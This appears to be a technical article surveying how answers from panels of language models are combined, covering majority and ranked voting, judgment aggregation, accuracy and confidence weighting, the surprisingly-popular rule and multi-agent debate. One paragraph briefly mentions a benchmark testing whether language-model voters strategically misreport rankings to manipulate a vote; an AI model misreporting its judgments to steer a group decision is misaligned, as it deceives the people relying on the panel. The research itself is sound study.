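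Three or fewer models were right on 22 of those 43 questions. Manrique and colleagues conclude that the collective "knows" the answer but that no unsupervised rule can recover it. They tested only a majority vote, so their evidence doesn't support a claim about every unsupervised rule. "Knows" is also too strong when only one model in fifteen picked the right option out of four. Chen shows that answer options can make a panel look more capable than it is. At least one model was right on each of 79 graduate-level science questions when given options, but all of them failed on 10 of those questions when they had to write their own answers.

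The panel also lost partly because it included weak models whose votes counted as much as Gemini's. The weakest scored 57.7%. Even so, the vote beat 11 of the 15 models and scored almost ten points higher than the average member, which scored about 75%. A user who didn't know which model was best at Colombian law would have done better, on average, with the vote than with a model picked at random.

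### When a mixed panel wins

It is therefore fairly easy for a majority vote to beat its average member but hard for it to beat its best one. In *Automated Malware Family Classification using Weighted Hierarchical Ensembles of Large Language Models* (2026), a plain majority vote was more accurate than any of the individual models on 200 samples of malicious software. In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, Kim (2026), who is not the Kim of the leaderboard study, formed every possible trio from 30 models and compared its majority vote with its best member on 356 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU benchmark. The vote won in 9.98% of the 4,060 trios. That comparison favors the best member because it uses the answer key to identify it. When Kim picked the best member on half the questions and made the comparison on the other half, the vote won in 18.7% of trios.

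Ali (2026), in *Quantifying Diversity of Thought*, explains the difficulty with a simple identity for two models. If the stronger model's accuracy exceeds the weaker one's by Δ, and only the weaker one is right on a share r of questions, then only the stronger one is right on a share r + Δ. For example, if the models score 80% and 70%, and only the weaker one is right on 8% of questions, then only the stronger one is right on 18%. Compared with using the stronger model alone, combining them can gain at most 8 percentage points but could lose up to 18.

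Pooling two models' answers can still be more accurate than using the stronger model alone if it gets right a larger fraction of the questions that only the weaker model had right than it gets wrong of those that only the stronger model had right. Ali had ten open models answer each question 24 times and pooled the answers of every possible pair, with the weaker model contributing 40% of the vote. On SuperGPQA, a large set of graduate-level questions, the pooled answer was right on 34% of the questions that only the weaker model had right and wrong on 17% of those that only the stronger model had right. At those rates, adding the weaker model improves accuracy roughly when the accuracy gap between the two models is smaller than the share of questions that only the weaker model gets right.

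Of the 45 pairs, 20 gained accuracy on SuperGPQA, 11 on GPQA Diamond and 7 on a set of digital-forensics tasks, where the models differed more in ability. Combining the two strongest models with equal votes raised accuracy on SuperGPQA from 69.0% to 70.8%.

Chen also found that the benefit of voting depends on the models being about equally good. Among all 455 trios from a pool of 15 models, the vote scored on average 2 points below the trio's best member on easier benchmarks and 10 points below on MMLU-Pro. But when the pool contained only six models of similar accuracy, a mixed panel of three beat three samples from the best model by an average of 2.7 points and won in all 60 random divisions of the data. On a mathematics benchmark, where the models' errors were more alike, the advantage was 2 points and could have been due to chance.

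### Choosing members for different errors

These results suggest choosing strong models that fail on different questions. In an experiment on true-or-false medical questions, Turkmen and colleagues built panels one model at a time, adding whichever model contributed the most new information about the right answer. Their panel of five was wrong 16.3% of the time, against 17.0% for the five most accurate models, four of which came from OpenAI. Both panels combined their answers using an estimate of the best possible rule, so the improvement might be smaller with a plain vote. A method that mainly avoided overlap did worse because it added weak models. The third model it chose was right 66.8% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the third model chosen by the information-based method.

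*Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* (2026) reports larger gains from choosing models that complement one another. Its panels scored 0.498 in one test, compared with 0.380 for the best single model, and 0.812 in another, compared with 0.786.

The rate at which models disagree is a simpler but less reliable sign of diversity, because it also rises when one model is worse. *Unified Multi-Task Relevance Modeling for E-Commerce* (2026) uses this sign, supporting its choice of three models by noting that two of them disagreed on 14.2% of test cases. For any two models, the average error rate equals the share of questions that both get wrong plus half the share that exactly one gets wrong. Two models that are each right 80% of the time might both fail on 10% of questions and split on 20%, or both fail on 5% and split on 30%. The second pair is more promising because its models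 fail together less often. Replacing one member of the first pair with a weaker model can also raise the split to 30%, even if the new model gets none of the questions that both original models missed.

Kim tested whether five measures of diversity in the trios predict anything beyond the members' ability. One of them, the share of questions that two models do not both get right, was almost the same as the members' average error rate, with a rank correlation of 0.991. The members' best and average accuracy explained 86% to 99% of the variation in three of the five measures. After Kim controlled for accuracy, only one measure, how often pairs of members failed on the same questions, was consistently related to the vote's gain over the best member. More shared failures went with a smaller gain, but the correlation was a modest −0.43 and ranged from −0.18 to −0.57 in other versions of the analysis.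 The measure was also of little use for finding the rare winning trios, scoring 0.597 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Pooling some of two models' answers and measuring the gain is a better way to predict how much they would benefit from pooling than a formula based on accuracy and shared errors. Ali used both methods to rank pairs of models by expected gain, with labelled questions and only two answers per model to each question. The ranking from measured gains correlated at 0.90 with the true ranking, compared with 0.73 for the formula.

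## Voting on rankings and on linked claims

A majority vote uses only each model's first choice. If a model gives a wrong answer slightly more probability than the right one, its vote adds nothing to the right answer's count. Social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual opinions into one decision, includes rules that use more information from each model. Some have each model rank the possible answers, and others split the question into separate claims and take a vote on each.

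### Five rankings and two winners

Suppose five models rank four possible answers, of which T is correct. Two models rank them X, T, Y, Z; two rank them Y, T, X, Z; and one ranks them T, X, Y, Z. Only one model puts T first, but the other four put it second.

| Rule | X | T | Y | Z | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality (first choices) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | X and Y tie |
| Instant runoff (final round) | 3 | out | 2 | out | X |
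| Reciprocal rank (1, ½, ⅓, ¼ points) | 3.17 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 1.25 | X |
| Borda count (3, 2, 1, 0 points) | 10 | 11 | 9 | 0 | T |
| Pairwise contests won | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | T |

Instant-runoff voting repeatedly removes the answer with the fewest first choices and passes its votes to the next remaining answer on each ballot. It eliminates Z first, then T, whose single vote passes to X, so X wins. The Borda count, which the French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in 1770, gives points for every position, so T's four second places put it ahead. T also wins every pairwise contest. It ranks above X and Y on three of the five ballots each, and above Z on all five. Reciprocal-rank voting also gives points for every position, but it rewards first places so heavily that X wins.

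First choices alone cannot show whether any answer beats every other one head to head. *Compare to Correct* (Hua, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which seven voters split 3–2–2 between A, B and C. With one set of lower preferences, B beats A by 4–3 and C by 5–2; with another, A beats both by 5–2.

A ranking rule can select a correct minority answer only if the models that prefer wrong answers still rank the correct one highly. If X were the correct answer in the example, the Borda count and the pairwise rule would both select a wrong answer from the same ballots.

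### Voting rules as estimates of the truth

The economist Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, developed Condorcet's idea that ballots are imperfect evidence about a true ranking. Suppose that each voter puts any given pair of options in the right order with probability p, which is above one half, and that all these judgments are independent. If s of the M pairwise judgments on the ballots agree with a particular ranking, the probability of those judgments, given that the ranking is true, is

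pˢ · (1 − p)ᴹ⁻ˢ.

The most likely ranking is therefore the one that agrees with the most pairwise judgments.

This method gives an answer even when the majorities form a cycle. In *Optimal Group Decisions*, Young (1994) uses an example from Condorcet in which 60 voters prefer a to b by 33–27, b to c by 42–18, and c to a by 35–25, so every option loses to another. The ranking b, c, a agrees with the most judgments, 42 + 35 + 27 = 104. The next best ranking is a, b, c, which agrees with 100. If p is 0.6, the observed votes are (0.6/0.4)⁴, or about five, times as probable under b, c, a as under a, b, c. With three options, the method amounts to ignoring the narrowest majority in the cycle, which here is the preference for a over b.

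An option that wins every pairwise contest always comes first in the most likely ranking, but it is not always the option most likely to be best. Young showed that the Borda count is sometimes a better guide to the best option. In another of Condorcet's examples, with 81 voters, Peter beats Paul 41–40 and Jack 60–21, while Paul beats Jack 69–12. Paul wins the Borda count by 109 points to 101. Let p be the chance that a voter judges a pair correctly. Under Young's assumptions, if all rankings are equally likely beforehand, Paul is more likely to be the best candidate when p is below about 0.515, and Peter is when p is higher. When voters are barely better than chance, Peter's one-vote lead over Paul is weaker evidence than the fact that Paul beat Jack by more than Peter did.

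Weak options can change the winner of a Borda count. In an example of Young's with 100 voters, b scores 117 points, a scores 105 and c scores 78. Adding three options that each lose to a, b and c reverses the order to c, a, b. The most likely ranking puts a, b and c in that order with or without the extra options. When models supply the candidate answers to an open-ended question, a few implausible suggestions could therefore decide a Borda count. *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational* notes that finding the most likely ranking is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast for every large set of options. With four options, however, a program only has to compare 24 rankings.

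Like Condorcet's jury theorem, Young's reasoning reverses when most models share a misconception, because p is then below one half for the answers concerned.

Ranked ballots also give a model more ways to misreport its opinion. If one of the models that prefer X in the five-model example ranked T last, by submitting X, Z, Y, T, then T's score would drop to 9 Borda points and X would win with 10. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark to measure whether language models do this, but reports no results for any model. It cites an earlier study of more than 100,000 other neural networks, which learned to manipulate the Borda count relatively easily and instant-runoff voting with more difficulty.

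### Ranked voting with language models

Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making*, surveyed 52 systems that combined several model agents. Most let one designated agent decide or took a plurality vote. None used ranked ballots. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, found that most systems still relied on majority voting, a judge or consensus.

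Zhao and colleagues then had ten copies of one model rank the options for each question, and applied several voting rules to the same ballots. They did this for eight models on three multiple-choice benchmarks. On MMLU, GPT-4 was right 75.6% of the time with one randomly chosen copy, 82.5% with a plurality vote and 81.9% with each of five ranking rules. Across the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, the Borda count scored higher than plurality voting in six, the same in two and lower in 16. Ranked pairs, a rule based on pairwise contests, scored between 0.6 points lower and 1.2 points higher than plurality.

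Four of the Borda count's six wins came on MMLU-Pro, where questions have up to ten options, so a full ranking carries more information. Its largest gain, from 22.2% to 24.5%, was with Llama-3-8B, but Zhao and colleagues attribute much of the variation between voting rules for that model to a shortage of valid ballots. Each panel contained copies of only one model, so the experiment does not show whether rankings help more when members have different weaknesses.

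In *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models*, Wang, Wang and Huang (2025) reported larger gains from a later experiment. They sampled eight responses per question, each ranking several candidate answers, and compared instant-runoff, Borda and reciprocal-rank voting with an ordinary majority vote on six datasets. Ranked voting raised average accuracy from 60.1% to 64.7–65.1% with Qwen-2.5-3B, a small model, and from 71.4% to 76.2–76.7% with GPT-3.5. With GPT-4-turbo, the strongest model they tested, accuracy rose only from 86.9% to 87.1–87.4%.

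These gains cannot be attributed to the voting rule alone, because the majority vote used responses to a different prompt, which asked for only one answer. Asking a model to rank alternatives may change its first choice. On WikiData, a set of factual questions, the ranked methods beat the ordinary vote even when each response listed only one candidate. The ranking rules cannot explain that advantage, because a single candidate leaves no lower preferences to count. Wang and colleagues also found that the top answer from a single ranked response was not consistently better than an ordinary answer, which suggests that the prompt alone does not explain all of the gains. Ranking did break some ties. On CommonsenseQA, 5.1% of majority votes were tied, compared with 2.3% to 4.4% of ranked votes. The comparison by Zhao and colleagues is better evidence about the rules, because it applied all the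 ranking rules and the plurality vote to the same ballots.

Hua and colleagues approximated pairwise contests without asking for rankings. Their method compares the confidence score of each response supporting one answer with that of each response supporting a rival. It combines the results into an advantage between −1 and 1, then multiplies the answer's vote count by e raised to that advantage. Suppose three responses support A and two support B, and both B responses have higher confidence than all three A responses. A's score falls to 3/e, or 1.1, and B's rises to 2e, or 5.4. If there are only two answers, one with more than e² (about 7.4) times as many votes as the other always wins, whatever the confidence scores.

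Across 33 combinations of model and benchmark, this raised accuracy by an average of about two percentage points over the corresponding votes. With Qwen3-8B, accuracy rose from 81.5% to as much as 86.7% on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest, and from 63.2% to as much as 65.0% on GPQA Diamond. Hua and colleagues also looked at questions that a plain vote got wrong even though the samples included a right answer. The confidence comparisons favored a correct answer in 70% to 92% of these cases, depending on the model and benchmark. That range doesn't measure how often they would favor a wrong answer when the vote was right. The accuracy gains, which reflect both effects, are much smaller.

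### When the answer depends on several claims

Some answers follow from other judgments. Suppose the contract requires 60 days' notice only if (A) both companies signed the amendment and (B) the amendment covers this kind of termination. Otherwise the notice period is 30 days. Three models review the contract.

| | A holds? | B holds? | A and B? | Notice period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 60 days |
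| Reviewer 2 | Yes | No | No | 30 days |
| Reviewer 3 | No | Yes | No | 30 days |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No | 30 days |

Each reviewer's judgments are consistent, but the majority accepts A, accepts B and rejects "A and B", a problem called the *discursive dilemma*. Voting on the conclusion gives 30 days, while voting on each premise and then deducing the conclusion gives 60. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) traces the problem to Kornhauser and Sager's 1986 work on court decisions, with earlier versions dating back to 1922.

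List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that the difficulty extends beyond majority voting. For linked claims like these, no procedure can do all of the following: accept any consistent individual judgments, treat all members alike, decide every claim by the same rule using only the votes on that claim, and always produce a complete and consistent set of group judgments. Premise voting does not decide every claim by the same rule, because it ignores the votes on the conclusion. Conclusion voting leaves the group's judgments incomplete, as *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) points out. The company learns that the panel chose 30 days, but not whether the panel thinks the amendment is unsigned or irrelevant.

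If A and B are both true, Reviewer 1 is in the minority but correct. Premise voting selects Reviewer 1's answer, while conclusion voting rejects it. If A is true and B is false, the right answer is 30 days, and premise voting rejects it even though most reviewers chose it. Those reviewers include Reviewer 3, who reached the right answer despite being wrong about both claims.

The better procedure depends on how reliable the reviewers are. Suppose that each reviewer is right about each claim with probability p, independently, and that all four combinations of true and false claims are equally likely beforehand. Given the votes in the table, the probability is p² that both claims hold, p(1 − p) that only A holds, p(1 − p) that only B holds, and (1 − p)² that neither holds. Premise voting is therefore more likely than conclusion voting to be right on this split only if p² exceeds one half, or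 p is above about 0.707. With three reviewers, the two procedures disagree only on splits of this kind. Over all possible votes, premise voting is right 90.1% of the time and conclusion voting 89.1% if p is 0.8, but the figures are 71.0% and 73.4% if p is 0.6.

Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006), in *Democratic answers to complex questions*, used Condorcet's jury theorem to compare premise voting and conclusion voting more generally. Premise voting is always better if the aim is to reach the truth for the right reasons. According to their companion chapter, *Democracy and Argument* (2004), if only the conclusion matters, premise voting is still better in most cases, but conclusion voting is sometimes more reliable.

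The number of claims matters too. Suppose three reviewers check a ten-step proof and each rejects a different step. All three reject the proof, but a majority vote on each step accepts all ten. If just one objection is correct, premise voting approves a flawed proof, because the two reviewers who missed the error outvote the one who found it.

### Which answers count as the same

Before a program can count votes on an open-ended question, it must group the replies that give the same answer. Suppose five models answer a question about a notice period with "30 days", "30 days", "60 days", "sixty days" and "two months". If the program compares exact text, 30 days wins with two votes. If it treats "60" and "sixty" as the same number, 30 and 60 days tie. If it also counts two months as 60 days, 60 days wins by three to two. But two months can be longer than 60 days (July and August have 62), so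 whether to treat them as the same answer depends on the contract and the purpose of the question.

Merging answers too much can also erase the right one. Suppose three models correctly reply "60 days", two reply "30 days" and two reply "30 business days". If the answers are counted separately, "60 days" wins 3–2–2. If a program extracts only the number, it combines the two wrong answers, and 30 wins 4–3.

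Multiple-choice questions avoid most of this difficulty, but a program still has to find the chosen letter in each reply. In the experiments on trios of models, Kim's program looked for a series of patterns, such as "ANSWER: X" or "The answer is X", and as a last resort took the final valid option letter. If a reply ended by explaining why option C is wrong, that last step could count it as a vote for C. The threshold for winning also affects whether a panel is scored as right. If four models split 2–1–1 and the two that agree are right, Kim's main rule, which requires more than half the votes, counts the panel as wrong, while the plurality rule in a second analysis counts it as right.

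## Weighting answers by accuracy, confidence and predicted popularity

A weighted vote can let a reliable minority outvote a less reliable majority if each member's weight reflects how likely it is to be right. A related method compares the votes an answer gets with the votes members predicted it would get.

### The best weights for independent voters

Nitzan and Paroush in 1982, and Shapley and Grofman in 1984, derived the best weights for independent voters on a question with two possible answers, A and B. Suppose the answers are equally likely beforehand and a voter is right with probability p. The voter chooses A with probability p if A is correct, and with probability 1 − p if B is correct. A vote for A therefore multiplies the odds that A is correct by p/(1 − p), and a vote for B divides them by that voter's p/(1 − p). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The answer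 more likely to be correct is the one whose supporters have the larger total weight, where each voter's weight is

w = ln(p / (1 − p)).

A voter that is right 50% of the time has weight 0. One that is right 40% of the time has weight −0.41, so its vote counts as evidence for the other answer.

In the contract example, suppose the two models that answered 60 days are each right 80% of the time and the other three are each right two-thirds of the time. Each of the two gets a weight of 1.39, and each of the three gets 0.69. The total weight is 2.77 for 60 days and 2.08 for 30 days, so 60 is twice as likely as 30 to be correct.

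A model with 95% accuracy has a weight of 2.94, while a model with 65% accuracy has a weight of 0.62. The stronger model can therefore outvote four of the weaker ones, but not five. It is right 61.5% of the time when it disagrees with all four, and 46.2% of the time when it disagrees with all five. In a panel of the strong model and four weaker ones, the strong model decides every question, so the weighted vote is right 95% of the time, compared with 85.8% for a plain majority. Adding a fifth weaker model raises the weighted vote's accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The weights help this panel mainly by preventing the weaker models from outvoting the strong one. Ai and colleagues proved that the best weighted vote is more accurate than every member unless one member's weight is at least as large as all the others' combined.

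They also extended the formula to questions with K options:

w = ln((K − 1) · p / (1 − p)).

The formula assumes that a model's wrong answers spread evenly over the wrong options. With four options, a model with 95% accuracy gets a weight of 4.04 and one with 65% accuracy gets 1.72, so three of the weaker models can outvote the stronger one if they agree. Three independent models would rarely pick the same wrong option by chance, but they would often do so if that option were a common misconception, and the formula would then give their agreement too much weight.

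Weighting answers by past accuracy cannot help choose among repeated samples from one model, because the samples all have the same accuracy and so get equal weights. Past accuracy is also only an average, so a model that is right on 95% of contracts might still miss most amendments.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

To measure accuracy directly, a company needs correct answers to similar questions. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating accuracy without them. It starts with the panel's majority answers as a provisional answer key and estimates how often each member mistakes one answer for another. It then uses those error rates to recalculate the probability of each answer, uses these probabilities as the new key, and repeats until the estimates stop changing much.

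Ai and colleagues estimate accuracy more directly, from how often models agree. If two models have accuracies p and q and err independently on two-option questions, they agree with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Three models give three agreement rates, which are enough to solve for their three accuracies. For example, if models 1 and 2 agree on 74% of questions, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, their accuracies are 90%, 80% and 70%.

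Both methods treat agreement as a sign of accuracy, so shared errors can distort their results. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 70% of the time, but the weaker two share most of their errors and agree with each other on 90% of questions. Each agrees with the strong model on 66%. The same equations now estimate the strong model's accuracy at 68% and each weaker model's at 95%, which would give each weaker model nearly four times the strong model's weight.

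*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that a larger panel does not necessarily solve the problem. The proof covers cases like one in which judges label items as positive or negative. On a negative item, 65% of the judges vote correctly. On a positive item, 95% of them vote the same way, but that shared vote is correct only four times in five. Each judge is better than chance. If half the items are positive, a weighted vote that assumes the judges are independent is wrong on about 10% of items, however many judges it includes. A better rule would also consider the size of the majority, since near-unanimity in either direction indicates a positive item.

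Balasubramanian and colleagues then built rules that use unlabelled votes to learn which judges tend to vote together. They tested these rules with six judge models on three tasks.

| Task | Plain majority | Weights assuming independence | Best rule modelling dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer the question? | 80% | 82% | 90% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 69% | 72% | 79% |
| Is a news summary accurate? | 60% | 61% | 68% |

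The summary result is the least secure because fitting the rule took 1,000 of the 1,100 items, which left at most about 100 for testing in each trial.

Weighting helped Kohli's nine-judge panel much less. Dawid and Skene's method gave the best stable result, closing 11% of the gap to independent voting. It raised accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5% on AlphaNLI but lowered it from 72.0% to 70.7% on MNLI. Weighting each judge in proportion to its measured accuracy raised accuracy on MNLI by only 0.2 points. It could hardly have raised it more, because the judges' accuracies, which ranged from 64.4% to 71.8%, were so close that any five judges outweighed any four. The weights could therefore change the result only when labels tied, which happened on 11 of the 1,000 questions. Weights based on the correlations between judges' errors closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority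 vote on AlphaNLI.

Weighting answers cannot correct an error that all the models share. In *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had three frontier models mark 761 student assignments. All three marked weak work too high and strong work too low. An average weighted by each model's past accuracy was no better than the best single model.

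### Confidence in the present answer

A model's confidence could give its answer a different weight on each question. If a model is *calibrated*, answers that it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and its confidence can replace p in the log-odds formula. Poor calibration can make the weight far too large. A model that reports 95% confidence but is right 65% of the time gets a weight of 2.94 instead of 0.62.

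Researchers measure a model's confidence by asking it for a percentage, by reading the probability it assigns to the words of its answer, or by sampling several answers and counting how many agree. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compared the first two measures in four models that answered without extended reasoning. Each measure's score was how often it rated a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so chance is 50%. Depending on the model and benchmark, word probabilities scored 62% to 80% and stated percentages 51% to 68%. But many widely used models do not reveal their word probabilities.

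Kumaran then showed each model its own answer and had it choose between giving that answer to a user and replying "I don't know". Stated confidence generally predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. A vote weighted by stated confidence would therefore tend to favour answers that models would choose to give, even when those answers are wrong.

Models also differ in their average stated confidence. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six frontier models tried to identify an answer by a 17-year-old author, and their averages ranged from 62% to 88%. At these averages, the most confident model would count four times as much as the least confident in a log-odds vote. Claude Fable 5 was slightly more confident when right, with a correlation of 0.12, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o were more confident when wrong. Rescaling each model's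 confidence to match its past accuracy would correct for the different averages, but it would not help with a model that gives nearly the same figure every time. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) provides more favourable evidence, reporting a clear but biased relationship between stated confidence and accuracy.

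Agreement across samples often distinguishes right from wrong answers better than stated confidence does. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found that agreement had about twice the resolution of stated confidence, meaning that it better separated groups of answers with different accuracies, but required about ten times as much computation. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that stated confidence did better, but it used only three extra samples per question, and each model made fewer than ten errors. All three extra samples supported the wrong answer in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet's eight.

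*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzes 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples per question. On GPQA Diamond, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini's samples agreed less on average (82% versus 89%), but its majority answers were right slightly more often (52% versus 48%). Weighting the two models' answers by agreement would therefore have given more influence to GPT-4.1, the less accurate model.

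In 2012, the psychologist Asher Koriat found a similar problem in people, whose confidence depended more on how widely others shared an answer than on whether it was correct. Taking the more confident person's answer in a pair improved accuracy on questions that most people got right, but the less confident person was more accurate on questions that most people got wrong. Ding's results suggest that the same can happen with language models. Models from different companies share errors, as Ding also found for some GPT and Claude models, so confidence weighting could strengthen a wrong majority even on a mixed panel.

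Confidence weighting can still raise average accuracy if confidence is informative on most questions. Hua and colleagues gained about two points over ordinary votes by comparing confidence, and Ai and colleagues cite significant gains from two earlier methods, *ReConcile* (2023) and *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025). Scores from a separate check can also serve as weights. *Training-free LLM Verification via Recycling Few-shot Examples* (2025) ranked a model's answers by a verification score and gave higher-ranked answers more weight. This improved on plain self-consistency, especially for Llama models. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, averaging stated confidence with agreement across samples produced no reliable improvement.

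A system can also use questions with known outcomes to learn how to combine probability estimates. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), rules learned this way had lower squared error than every individual model and the classical combination methods.

### The surprisingly popular answer

In 2017, Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed a rule that can find a correct minority answer even when the majority is confident. Each voter answers the question and also predicts how others will answer. The rule picks the *surprisingly popular* answer, the one that gets more votes than the voters' average prediction.

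One of their examples is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. (The capital is Harrisburg.) Suppose 65% of voters say yes. Those who say yes predict that 85% will say yes, and those who say no predict 75%. The average prediction is

0.65 × 85% + 0.35 × 75% = 81.5%.

"Yes" gets 65% of the vote, less than predicted. "No" gets 35%, well above the predicted 18.5%, so "no" wins.

The rule works here because people who know that Harrisburg is the capital also expect many others to choose Philadelphia, while those who choose Philadelphia have less reason to expect disagreement. The figures fit a crowd whose members know that about 91% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 65% would if it were not, but are unsure which is true. Every prediction of the yes vote then lies between 65% and 91%. The actual yes vote is 65% if the truth is "no", which is below the average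 prediction, and 91% if the truth is "yes", which is above it. The correct answer is therefore surprisingly popular in both cases, provided the crowd is large and its expectations are about right.

### Two algorithms for panels of models

Ai and colleagues adapted both log-odds weights and the surprisingly popular rule to panels of language models. Their Optimal Weight algorithm uses the log-odds formula given earlier. If the models err independently and their accuracies are known, no other rule using the same answers does better on average. When the accuracies are unknown, two versions of the algorithm estimate them. OW-L uses agreement rates, while OW-I uses the results of a second algorithm, Inverse Surprising Popularity (ISP), as a provisional answer key.

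ISP needs no answer key, but it needs the panel's answers to many questions. It uses them to calculate how often one model gives a particular answer when another gives the same answer or a different one. From these frequencies, it predicts each answer's votes as if each model had given a different answer from the one it gave, then picks the answer whose actual vote most exceeds this prediction. A direct adaptation of the surprisingly popular rule would instead base the prediction on the answers the models actually gave.

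With two options, both rules reduce to weighted votes. The direct adaptation weights each model by how often it disagrees with the others on average, while ISP weights it by how often it agrees. Suppose two models are always right and two others guess at random. The accurate models each agree with the other models two-thirds of the time on average, and the guessers half the time. If the accurate models choose one answer and the guessers both choose the other, the direct adaptation picks the guessers' answer and ISP picks the right one.

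Ai and colleagues attribute the original rule's weaker performance to language models having fewer systematic biases than human crowds. The change of input may matter as much. Prelec and colleagues' voters predict the vote on the question at hand, so an informed minority can show that it expects a popular mistake. Average agreement across other questions, which replaces those predictions, can't show that anyone expects a mistake on this one.

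The guarantee for ISP is also limited. Ai and colleagues proved that ISP gives the right answer a larger average margin than majority voting does if every model is at least as accurate as guessing and errors are independent. This advantage shrinks as the number of options grows, and a larger average margin need not mean more right answers. Ai and colleagues extended the proof to questions of varying difficulty, but still assumed that the right answer is each model's most likely answer to every question, which excludes questions on which a misconception is most popular.

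Shared errors can make ISP choose the wrong answer. A panel might contain the two models from the earlier example, which are each right 70% of the time and agree on 90% of questions, plus two models that are each right 90% of the time and err independently. Each weaker model agrees with the other panel members 74% of the time on average, and each stronger model 71%. When the weaker pair gives one answer and the stronger pair gives another, ISP picks the weaker pair's answer, although the stronger pair is right in about 97% of these cases.

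Ai and colleagues tested their algorithms on three datasets, using a main panel of GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4. For UltraFeedback, the models chose the better of two chatbot replies; for MMLU, they answered four-option exam questions; and for ARMMAN, they predicted whether a mother in an Indian health programme would listen to her next message. On each dataset, OW-L and OW-I had the same accuracy.

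| Rule | UltraFeedback | MMLU | ARMMAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal Weight (OW-L or OW-I) | 73.66% | 90.37% | 85.78% |
| ISP | 73.26% | 90.01% | 85.78% |
| Dawid and Skene's method | 73.08% | 90.10% | 85.49% |
| Majority vote | 72.21% | 89.32% | 85.24% |
| Surprisingly popular (adapted) | 72.25% | 88.26% | 84.60% |
| Best single model | 73.14% | 91.02% | 85.32% |

Optimal Weight was 0.5 to 1.5 points more accurate than a majority vote. On UltraFeedback, it corrected 2,545 of the majority vote's errors and introduced 1,727 new ones. It beat the best single model on two datasets, though finding that model requires an answer key. Across 16 panels and three datasets, OW-L was more accurate than majority voting in 47 of 48 comparisons, and OW-I and ISP were each more accurate in 46.

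Much of the gain may come from breaking ties. A panel of four often splits two to two, and a majority vote then picks at random. On UltraFeedback, OW-L scored 73.66% whether the panel included the stronger or the weaker Llama model, so Llama's vote apparently made no difference. If so, the weighted vote is a majority vote of the other three models, which resolves every tie but never overturns a three-to-one majority.

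Ai and colleagues also tested Optimal Weight on a harder set of 13,886 MMLU questions, on which at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option. Accuracy rose from 17.23% with a plain vote to 24.79% with Optimal Weight. A plain vote can be right on such a question only if the other two models are both right and the random tie-break selects their answer. Its score therefore implies that about 34% of the questions were ties. Resolving 72% of those ties correctly would produce the whole improvement, even if Optimal Weight never recovered a correct answer that had been outvoted.

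The largest gain, 14.2 points, came on ARMMAN with a panel of Phi-4 and three weaker models. OW-L scored 84.30% and the majority vote 70.10%. OW-I scored 68.53% with the same panel, less than the majority vote, so the two ways of estimating accuracy do not always lead to similar weights. OW-L also scored 84.30% in every other panel that included both Phi-4 and GPT-3.5, four in all, whichever Qwen and Llama models completed them, which suggests that it simply followed Phi-4.

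Balasubramanian and colleagues warn that estimates of how pairs of models answer may require many questions and may become unreliable when the kind of question changes. Ai and colleagues found that their methods still beat a majority vote, both when panels included models from the same family and when they included all eight models in the study. But the eight-model panel was less accurate than a panel of only the four stronger models. On MMLU, the two versions of Optimal Weight scored 88.49% and 88.64% with eight models, compared with 90.37% with four. The estimated weights were therefore not ideal, since ideal weights could have ignored the four weaker models.

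## When a model with the right answer gives way to the others

Voting and weighting treat each model's answer as fixed. If the models deliberate first, a correct minority may give up its answer before the vote, and no weighting of the final answers can then recover it.

### How a debate works

Researchers usually call this kind of deliberation *multi-agent debate*, although the models need not take opposing sides. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, describe the standard procedure:

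1. Each model answers the question alone and explains its reasoning.
2. In each later round, every model receives the question, its own previous reply and the other models' previous replies, and writes an updated answer. All the models do this at the same time, whereas in sequential answering each model sees only the answers that came before its own.
3. After a fixed number of rounds, often two or three, a program takes a majority vote on the latest answers.

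In the second step, a model is typically prompted to treat the other replies as additional advice. Some versions show each model only a few of the other replies, and others have one central model read them all and write the update.

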